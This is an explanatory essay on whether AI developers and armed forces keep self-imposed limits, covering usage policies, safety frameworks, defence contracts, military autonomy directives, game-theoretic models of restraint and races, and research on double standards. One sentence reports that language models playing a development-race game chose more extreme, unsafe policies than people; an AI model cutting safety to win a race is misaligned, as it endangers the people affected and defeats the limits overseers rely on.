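# Whether AI developers and militaries keep to self-imposed limits on the use of their own systems

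## What a self-imposed limit is and how it can fail

A self-imposed limit is a restriction that an actor places on its own conduct although no law requires it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish many such limits, in the form of lists of uses they refuse to support and plans to delay or withhold a system that turns out to be dangerous. Armed forces publish them too, mostly as rules on how much a human must decide before a weapon fires. It is much less clear whether companies and armed forces keep to these limits when doing so could mean losing a contract, a lead over a rival or an advantage in battle. States and firms also often condemn others for a use of AI that they allow themselves, which is a double standard if the two uses are alike in the respects that matter.

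A published promise answers neither question. It records what a developer or military was willing to commit to on the day of publication, often before anyone had offered it much incentive to break the commitment. The organization that made the promise can usually rewrite it, decides what its words mean, and may be the only one able to see whether it is being kept.

### Four kinds of limit

A usage policy sets the terms on which a company lets customers use its AI system, including the uses it forbids. The US company Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models bars customers from using them to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", including software for targeting and fire control. Anthropic itself monitors use and can suspend or cut off a customer. Such a policy therefore contains a rule for customers and an implied promise by the company to enforce it, and either can be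 broken without the other. A customer who lies about its purpose breaks the rule, but the company breaks its promise only if it finds out, or deliberately avoids finding out, and keeps supplying the customer.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its most capable models and responding if they become dangerous. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review with advisers from 30 countries. Most frameworks work as if-then rules. The developer sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer commits to measures that range from stronger safeguards, such as restricted access, to a pause in development. Many of these measures are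 voluntary. A few jurisdictions have begun to write some such practices into law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and those limits are then no longer self-imposed.

Limits also appear as terms in government contracts. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to supply AI for classified work to the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons as one of the company's red lines. The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower. It lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the weapons restriction applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A signed contract is legally binding, but the limit still counts as self-imposed because no law obliged OpenAI to ask for it.

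Military directives and political declarations make up the fourth kind of limit. In a political declaration, states announce how they intend to behave without signing a treaty. The best-known directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, though it is commonly believed to. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons outside a few mostly defensive categories must also pass a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. Soldiers must obey the directive, but the Department's leadership can replace it.

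### Five ways to fail

Suppose a company puts one sentence on its website: "We will not supply AI for weapons."

A breach is conduct that violates a limit while the limit is still in force. For example, a company sells a guidance model to a missile manufacturer while its own policy still forbids the sale. Most people mean this when they talk about a broken promise. It is probably also the failure that a well-advised organisation has least reason to commit, since it has easier ways to escape the limit.

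A self-imposed limit can fail through revision, a change to the text that permits what it used to forbid. For example, a company that had ruled out weapons work could rewrite its pledge as "We will not supply AI for weapons that break international law" and sign with a missile manufacturer a week later, without ever contradicting its published words. Google dropped its weapons pledge altogether in 2025. An edit that doesn't change what is permitted is not a revision. When Anthropic reworded its rules on law enforcement, it stated that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited", a claim anyone can check by comparing the two texts. The same announcement did include a revision, whatever its merits, because it replaced a blanket restriction on political uses with a narrower one against deception, disruption of elections and voter targeting.

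With an exemption, the actor lifts a limit for named users or uses but keeps it for others, as in "We will not supply AI for weapons, except to our own country's defence ministry." Anthropic's policy allows for exemptions by letting the company tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected government entities as an example and keeps the bans on weapons and domestic surveillance, so a reader can at least see what the company has lifted.

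A general power to waive is much harder to judge. The Department of Defense allows its deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need", which is when the reviews would be most burdensome. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a civilian department, has gone further with its internal AI rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a September 2026 revision lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", after documenting the reasons and within existing law and government-wide policy. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. That overstates it a little, because having to document reasons and stay within the law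 restrains the officer somewhat. Bowman also objected that the officer need not notify Congress or the public and that waivers have no expiry date. This objection is harder to answer, because it means outsiders cannot tell whether a prohibition is still in force.

A company can reinterpret a limit without changing its wording. If it decides that "weapon" means only the thing that explodes, software that picks out targets becomes "decision support", which the company may sell. Military rules also leave plenty of room for reinterpretation. The Department's directive has a glossary, but it does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new edition for keeping the ambiguous phrase from 2012. One defence of the vagueness is that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates, as the US told the United Nations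 in a 2016 statement cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A battery that must stop an incoming missile within seconds does need a different rule from a drone hunting vehicles near a town. But this flexibility also means that very little conduct clearly violates the requirement.

People can also stretch the meaning of defined terms. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a general class, such as every tank of one model, does not. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack such a formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for the individual tanks. A commander who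 decides that they may widens the permission without changing the text.

The last failure is silent lapse, in which the limit's wording and meaning stay the same but the work of enforcing it stops. For example, the three people who vetted the company's customers leave, and nobody replaces them. If the company had promised to vet customers, this would also be a breach. But it promised only an outcome, so it doesn't break its promise until an arms maker signs up unnoticed. Even the organisation that set the limit may not notice a lapse. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 organisations by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that few of them systematically check whether their documented controls match what happens in practice.

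Conduct that a limit never covered does not violate it. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that the 2023 directive applies only to the Department of Defense, not to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones abroad. A CIA drone that chose its own targets would therefore not violate the directive. The directive also excludes mines and autonomous cyber capabilities, and critics may fairly call such a limit too narrow.

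### Kept, or never tested

If the company has never supplied AI for weapons after ten years, outsiders can't tell from that record whether it turned down several lucrative offers or never received one, perhaps because its only product writes advertising copy.

A self-imposed limit is tested only when the developer or military could break it and would lose something by keeping it. Unless both are true, compliance is little evidence that the limit will hold when tested. For example, a framework that requires a halt at some level of danger is untested as long as no model comes near that level, and an army gives up nothing by banning armed drones while its drones cannot aim.

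Restraint on the battlefield is especially easy to misread, because it may reflect distrust of a weapon rather than commitment to a limit. Just Security describes Altius drones, made by the US defence company Anduril, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves. An operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Just Security notes that such policies often stem from technical weaknesses, such as exposure to hacking and the risk of hitting the wrong target. A commander who distrusts the drone would keep a person in charge even without a policy. The policy is tested when the drone has become reliable, or the enemy jams its radio link, and waiting for the operator means losing the target.

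Some tests of a self-imposed limit are also more demanding than others. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model might help someone make biological weapons, and each applied stronger safeguards. This showed that the companies would adopt extra safeguards, but not that they would accept a halt, since they still released the models.

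### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Changes to a limit's text are the easiest failure to document. The Department of Defense cleared its directive for public release, and the cover names the edition it replaced. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is still publicly available, and the DHS waiver became known even though the department issued its revision quietly. Contracts are harder to document because outsiders generally see only what a party chooses to publish.

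Conduct is far harder to observe, especially in war. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct statement from the Defense Department that it has not. If a drone can operate with or without human control, identifying the drone does not show whether a person chose the target. After a 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had operated there without human control. Its manufacturer disputes this.

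Limits that hold usually leave the least evidence. A company that turns down a customer has no sale to report and seldom has a reason to announce the refusal. Some refusals become known because the customer makes the dispute public, as the US government did with Anthropic in early 2026. Known cases therefore overrepresent failures and public disputes, and nobody can calculate from them what share of all limits holds.

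| What happened | What can reveal it | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Leaks, court records, investigations of incidents, reports from a battlefield | Violations that no insider or victim reports |
| Revision | Two dated versions of the text | The reason for the change |
| Exemption | The text itself, or a disclosed contract | How often the actor uses it |
| Reinterpretation | Official statements or legal opinions, set beside conduct | Readings that circulate only inside the organisation |
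| Silent lapse | Missing reports, staff departures, studies that score firms against their promises | Whether checks continue in private |
| Limit kept under test | A documented temptation and a documented refusal | Refusals that nobody announced |

The table omits formal models and laboratory experiments because they cannot show that a particular limit failed. They help explain when an actor has reason to keep a promise and how people judge their own conduct compared with that of others.

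Much of the evidence in the middle column depends on verification, a way for someone other than the party that promised a limit to tell whether it is being kept. OpenAI claims it can check that the Department of War respects the red lines because its models run only in the cloud, where the company can operate classifiers, software that flags forbidden uses. Even if this works as OpenAI describes, the public, to whom OpenAI announced the red lines, has no comparable way to check on OpenAI.

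## Models of when a limit is worth keeping

Verification matters partly because a rival can respond only to a breach it notices. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate how much the rival must notice for restraint to be worthwhile. The standard tool is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the political scientist Xinyuan Dai says has shaped most research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

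### Two rivals under the same limit

Suppose two AI developers have promised not to sell targeting software, and each decides every year whether to keep the promise. If both keep it, each earns R that year. If both breach, each earns P. A developer that breaches alone earns T, while the other earns less than P. Since T > R > P, both prefer mutual restraint to mutual breach, but each does best by breaching alone. If they made this choice only once, both would breach, because breaching pays more whatever the other does.

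Repetition helps make a limit worth keeping because a breach this year can cost money in later years. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives to next year's earnings compared with this year's. At δ = 0.9, $1 million next year is worth $900,000 today. A low δ can reflect impatience, or a real chance that somebody will win the race and end the competition before next year.

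Suppose each developer always sees a breach and responds by breaching for ever. A developer that keeps its promise earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). One that breaches earns T once and P in every later year. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For example, if T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a breach gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint is worthwhile when δ is at least 2/4, or 0.5.

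Now suppose the rival detects a breach only with probability q. The breach still gains T − R at once. If the rival notices, the breacher loses R − P in every later year, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. If the rival doesn't notice, mutual restraint continues as before. Restraint therefore pays when qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, or

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

A developer that plans to breach every year until caught faces the same threshold, since it is repeating the same gamble. With the numbers above, a detection rate of about 11% a year is enough at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.6 it must be about 67%, and at δ = 0.5 detection must be certain. Fairly poor verification can therefore be enough for patient rivals. But the required rate rises in proportion to the immediate gain from a breach. If T goes from 5 to 9, that gain triples, and so does the detection rate needed at δ = 0.9, to 33%. Two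 developers that kept to the limit for years when offered small contracts could therefore both breach it for a large one, even if neither had become less honest.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that the two rivals are identical, that their payoffs never change, and that a developer that catches a breach retaliates forever, even though both would earn more by resuming restraint. Mutual breach is also stable, because neither side gains by returning to restraint alone. So restraint can last under the conditions the formulas give, but it may not.

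The formula for q also assumes that a developer can't detect a rival's breach from its own losses. A developer that keeps its promise while the other breaches earns less than R that year. If it could work out why, it would need no inspector and q would be close to 1. The formula fits cases such as secret military research, where the losses come late or have other plausible explanations, but it fits a publicly announced defence contract badly.

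False alarms raise the detection rate needed to sustain restraint. If inspectors wrongly report a breach with probability f in any year when both sides complied, restraint is worth less because it will probably collapse anyway, and the threshold becomes q ≥ f + (1 − δ + δf)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)). With f at 5% and δ at 0.9, the required detection rate nearly doubles, from 11% to 21%.

A better agreement can also reduce the temptation to defect, which is T in the formulas above. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assesses AI agreements between two blocs by how much defecting first improves a bloc's chance of winning the race. It concludes that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, because they make it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

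*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that the situation stays the same. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause AI development, and each pays for monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered 3.2. A 32% chance of catching a secret advance before the follower overtakes the paused leader is enough to deter it, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Overtaking takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, because both countries keep adding computing power. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive to achieve the same 32%, and from month 18.9 it costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

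The dates deserve little weight. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control on which the payoffs are based. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. The cheating is therefore only worth deterring if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A government that cheats despite the 32% risk still succeeds 68% of the time, which may be unacceptable to a rival that fears for its survival. The more robust point is that if the time available to respond shrinks, an agreement that was worth keeping when signed can cease to be worth keeping even if no one's intentions change.

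### A limit that no rival shares

A company that publishes a usage policy has usually made no deal with its competitors, so they have promised no restraint that they could withdraw if it broke the policy. Its reasons for keeping the limit have to come from customers who prefer a careful supplier, staff who would otherwise leave, a good reputation with regulators, or the conscience of its leaders.

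Suppose being trusted to keep a limit is worth v a year to a company. If the company breaks the limit, outsiders find out with probability q, and it loses that value for good. A one-off contract that violates the limit would bring in g. Refusing the contract pays when g ≤ qδv/(1 − δ), where δ is the annual discount factor. With v = 1, δ = 0.9 and certain discovery, the company should refuse any contract worth less than 9. If the chance of discovery is 50%, it should accept anything above 4.5. Reputation can therefore protect a limit against ordinary temptations, but a large enough contract will always make breaking it profitable.

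Conscience doesn't depend on q. An executive who would be ashamed of a secret sale would feel that shame even if nobody found out, although the board can replace the executive. Staff fall somewhere in between, since they often see what customers can't.

A company can also try to save its reputation by rewriting the limit before it signs the contract. This would achieve little in the game between two rivals, because each responds to what the other does. Customers and staff may also respond to the wording, and may forgive an announced revision more easily than a concealed breach, though how harshly audiences punish broken promises has to be measured in experiments.

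Promising not to do something can worsen the consequences of doing it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) illustrates this with the 1972 treaty that restricted anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. If the Soviet Union had built such a system without a treaty, the United States would have built its own or responded in some other suitable way. Building one in violation of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and endangered cooperation for a long time. By the same logic, a company that drops a promise may end up worse off than one that never made it, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to avoid making them.

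The harder problem with an unshared limit is time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a developer announces that it will halt if a model reaches some capability threshold. The announcement earns trust and requires no immediate sacrifice, because no model is close. Two years later, a model crosses the threshold. The developer has already benefited from the trust, and halting would now cost it months of revenue. If it decides afresh, it may well release the model. Anyone who foresaw this would have discounted the promise from the beginning, so a developer that wants to be believed must commit itself in a way it can't easily reverse.

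Chayes and Chayes make a similar concession about treaties. A state's incentives may have changed by the time it has to comply, especially if it gave up more than it received. They reply that by then the commitment has created expectations in others, which the state must take into account. Those expectations do give the state another reason to keep its promise, but that reason may not be strong enough.

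Time inconsistency differs from learning something new. A developer that discovers it had greatly overestimated a danger has a good reason to revise its threshold. But a developer that gives in will usually cite new information too, and outsiders often can't tell the two apart.

Some proposed limits don't constrain a lab until its lead is most at risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how a single lab could pace itself, includes a rule that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. The lab carries on as usual until it reaches the cap, and must then slow down and move computing power into safety research. In Gan's simulation, a cap of this kind slows the leader late in development, when its rival can catch up at a high level of capability.

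*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The paper adds that investors have bet on rapid development. It cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments this large make a pause more expensive for as long as they run.

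Gan's results for countries are less gloomy. The follower in that model gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, and this source runs out as the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped. A six-month lead therefore lasts about 12 months. If the leader pauses alone for those 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% reached if both pause. This result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. Without that assumption, the probability is 79% even if both pause for 24 months. The disagreement over unilateral restraint is therefore largely about whether a careful winner could protect everyone from a careless runner-up, which none of these models can settle.

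### Races in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e measures hostility, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

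When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1.

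The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more hostility generally raise the risk. More surprisingly, information about the teams' abilities generally raises it too. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners. Better detection supports restraint in the repeated game, but there it reveals how rivals behave, not how capable they are. A disclosure rule that showed only whether a rival had kept its limit would avoid the problem, though real inspections tend to reveal something about ability as well.

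The teams in this model race only once, make no promises and can't monitor one another. The model therefore explains why a developer would want to abandon a safety limit, but it can't show whether a pledge would stop the developer from doing so.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that every state will cut safety work to the minimum. In its formula, each state values its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, and safety work slows capability down. But the formula includes no loss from a disaster, so a state with no opponent would make the same cut, and rivalry can't explain the result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams do lose from a disaster, and two moderately hostile teams take full precautions when they know nothing about either team's ability.

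*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to a model of a development race. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds for a prize much larger than their earnings along the way. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and spends nothing on precautions, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, and the simulation tracks which strategies spread.

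Two unsafe developers win prizes 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they are better off if their chance of avoiding disaster is above two in three, which means a risk below 33%. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the whole prize, so unsafe conduct spreads whenever the risk is below about 78%. The problem arises between 33% and 78%, where all developers would do better if all were safe, but imitation leads most of them to take risks.

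Before the race, the two developers may pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both join. Some developers keep the pledge and punish a partner who breaks it, some keep it but don't punish, and some cheat. Those who refuse to pledge are either openly unsafe or safe anyway. When the risk is low, the open risk-takers dominate, which is the best result for the group. In the lower part of the problem zone, developers who pledge and punish dominate, and at higher risks most are safe without any pledge. Letting developers stay out is useful because the pledgers can recognise the risk-takers and stop making sacrifices for them. When punishment is inefficient, cheats start to appear.

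"Voluntary" in the title applies only to joining. If a developer joins and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down, and the simulation assumes that every breach is caught. Most published AI policies have no comparable enforcement. Competitors can't slow a company down for quietly ignoring its own rules, so Han and colleagues' result supports enforceable agreements much more strongly than it supports one-sided promises.

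The developers in that simulation also stay either safe or unsafe for the whole race, whereas real developers can react to their position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a short version of the race, with at least five rounds and then a 20% chance of ending after each one. Players tended to become unsafe when they fell behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and found their policies more extreme than people's. It also points out that unsafe play always earns more within a round. Unsafe play increases the risk of losing everything at the end, but a trailing player can easily decide to worry about that later.

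A limit also has to restrict the behavior that creates the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three labs that race through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while full coordination lowers it to about 4%. Labs could comply fully with the spending rule and still race. The 18-month figure is not independent evidence of how fast real labs would go, because it partly reflects the paper's choice to set the strength of competition so that racing labs put half their computing power into research.

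### What a high rate of compliance means

Many scholars of international law believe that states mostly comply with their treaties, even though keeping a limit may often be unprofitable. Chayes and Chayes share this assumption but argue that nobody can verify it. Iraq, for example, always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and they ask how one should weigh the compliance against the violations. They argue instead that states tend to comply because recalculating every decision takes a lot of resources, officials are used to following rules, and states negotiate treaties that suit their interests in the first place.

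"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that most treaty violations aren't deliberate. Treaty language is ambiguous, some governments lack the money or expertise to do what they promised, and the social and economic changes that treaties require take time. The paper recommends clearer rules, technical help and greater openness, and argues that punishment matters little.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued against this view with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras make few mistakes even after a 75% cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States may likewise comply so well because they choose to sign treaties that demand little. The important measure is the depth of cooperation, which is how far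 a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

One model is a repeated game between two states that would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. At a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if states punish a violation for two periods. The largest sustainable cut is about 37%, and it requires permanent punishment. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

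Most of the historical cases that Downs and colleagues cite fit their argument. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze Soviet and American land-based missile launchers at about their existing numbers, and its successor allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The late Cold War treaties that eliminated or sharply reduced whole classes of weapons are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they were deep but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the earlier arms build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. That may be right, but it also shows how much the measure of a treaty's depth depends on a guess about what states would have done without it.

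Both camps can cite the case of oil tankers. For more than two decades, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. From 1978 a new agreement required them to install separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Anyone can see whether a ship has the tanks, which supports Chayes and Chayes on openness. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Openness alone would probably have achieved much less, since the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

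Incapacity, one of the innocent explanations, carries over only partly to self-imposed limits on AI. It excuses some failures to do what one promised, such as testing every model for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, but it rarely excuses doing what one promised not to do. Any company can refrain from signing a contract, just as any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as Chayes and Chayes themselves note.

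Ambiguity applies better to self-imposed limits, but a party may interpret ambiguous terms in its own favour. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense set up a legal unit to check that its missile defence tests complied with the ABM treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests judged the same way. A developer that writes its own limit can also choose how ambiguous to make it.

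The orchestra problem is presumably worse for self-imposed limits than for treaties, because a company writing its own policy has no treaty partner to demand stricter terms. Downs and colleagues suggest judging how demanding a commitment is by comparing it with the situation when the parties signed it, or with the trend beforehand. For an AI developer, that means asking whether the limit made it give up customers or plans it already had.

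These models also explain why the people who make rules may want them weak. Political leaders who support free trade expect occasional pressure to protect some industry, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when they badly need to. An executive who writes a waiver into a safety policy may be making the same calculation.

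## Theories and experiments on double standards

*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* distinguishes two kinds of conduct that psychologists call "moral hypocrisy": failing to do what one says is right, and judging others more strictly than oneself. A company that secretly breaks its own weapons ban is hypocritical in the first sense. A state that condemns a rival's autonomous weapons while building similar ones applies a double standard, even if it never promised not to build them. Most of the research concerns the first kind, but it is relevant to double standards because someone who condemns an act usually implies that they don't do it.

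### Why states keep norms they break

The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty*, uses "organized hypocrisy" for long-lasting norms that states frequently violate. His main example is the principle that states stay out of each other's internal affairs. *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011) describes two ways for a ruler to decide. A ruler following a logic of appropriateness does what a state is supposed to do, while one following a logic of consequences does what brings the best results, which for Krasner mostly means staying in power. No authority above states can reconcile the two, and some norms, such as non-intervention and universal human rights, contradict each other. Rulers therefore keep endorsing a norm even though they break it when that benefits them.

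States that violate the norm against intervention could drop it, but they benefit from its survival, as a law-journal review of *Sovereignty* explains. A government that interferes abroad still wants others to stay out of its own affairs. This accounts for double standards, because a state often does best when everyone else keeps the rule.

Krasner took the idea of organised hypocrisy from Nils Brunsson, a scholar of organisations, so it should apply to companies at least as well as to states. An AI developer may have staff who want restraint and a government customer who wants none, and it can offer the staff a published principle and the customer a flexible contract. Unlike a state, a company has a government above it, but that government has little reason to enforce a promise that no law required, especially if it is the customer.

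The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. Whether a state keeps or breaks a norm, one can conclude afterwards that it was following its interests. To predict what a state will do, researchers have to measure its interests separately, before seeing how it acts.

Martha Finnemore (2008) argues in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* that a state far stronger than all others often fails to get its way because it needs its power to be seen as legitimate, and only other states can grant that legitimacy. To gain it, the state endorses principles and builds institutions that it will sometimes want to disregard. In her view, a moderate amount of hypocrisy helps the state reconcile its ideals with its interests, but too much destroys its legitimacy. An essay quoted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) adds that American hypocrisy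 matters more than that of other countries because most of the world lives within an order that the United States built. By the same reasoning, a developer that campaigns for industry-wide safety rules has more to lose from a double standard than a competitor that never campaigned for them.

Weaker parties can exploit this exposure. Kelly Greenhill, in *Weapons of Mass Migration*, studied governments that create or threaten a flow of refugees to extract concessions. She found more than fifty attempts, well over half of which succeeded. Liberal democracies are the most likely targets, because a government that has committed itself to human rights faces what Greenhill calls "hypocrisy costs" if it turns the refugees away. But the success rate doesn't show how much of the pressure came from hypocrisy. Refugees also cost money and divide domestic interest groups, and North Korea has used the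 tactic against China, which has far fewer liberal commitments. For an AI company, the weaker party might be an employee or a campaign group that quotes the company's principles back at it. They have this leverage only if the company has published principles, which gives a cautious company another reason not to publish any.

Frank Schimmelfennig, another political scientist, goes further and argues that public arguments can bind the people who make them. His example is the European Union's eastern enlargement. Western leaders would have preferred to offer the applicants only a trade association, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?*. But they had long presented the union as a community of liberal democracies, and supporters of enlargement used that language against them. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical action.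 The reluctant governments could not openly refuse without disowning their own values, so they gave way step by step, which he calls rhetorical entrapment. President Zelenskyy tried the same method by pressing the Netherlands to say publicly if it saw no place for Ukraine in the union.

Krasner expects the gap between words and conduct to last, while Schimmelfennig expects argument to narrow it. Much depends on the audience, because entrapment works on members of a community who care what the other members think and identify with its values. A government has few such ties to a military rival and can dismiss the rival's accusations as propaganda. The ties are much stronger between a developer and researchers it recruited by promising safety. How much a government or developer stands to lose probably matters too, since enlargement threatened no western government's survival.

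### Coin flips and unfair tasks

These theories assume that actors know what they are doing, but experiments on individuals suggest that some people avoid examining their own behavior closely. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female students. Each student had to assign two tasks, one to herself and one to another participant she would never meet. One task offered a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and paid nothing extra. The other participant would not learn that anyone had chosen.

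Of the first 20 students, 16 gave themselves the better task. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that they rated their choice at 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), while those who took the dull task rated theirs at 8.4. The researchers then told another 20 students that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance, and left them alone with a coin. Ten flipped it. Nine of them got the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. If all ten who flipped had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%, so several had almost certainly ignored the result. Yet those who flipped and took the better task rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

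In later versions, the team labelled the sides of the coin to prevent confusion about what each side meant, and secretly watched the students. The labels made no difference. Students who flipped the coin and then went against the result rated themselves at 5.56, still well above the 3.89 of those who never flipped. When students knew the other participant would hear how they had assigned the tasks, 80% used the coin, but just as many ended up with the better task.

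With a mirror on the wall, the suspicious excess of lucky flips disappeared, presumably because people who see themselves compare their behaviour with their beliefs. But this happened only if the researchers had stated the standard of fairness beforehand. *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, the team's 1999 paper, found that without a stated standard, the mirror led people to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour. Four participants then said that taking the better task for oneself was the most moral choice.

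Researchers disagree about whether such people deceive themselves or only others. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies in which 320 participants divided money between themselves and someone else. They were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. They seem to have been consciously managing appearances, since someone who sincerely believed in letting a coin decide would have accepted a toss they couldn't fudge.

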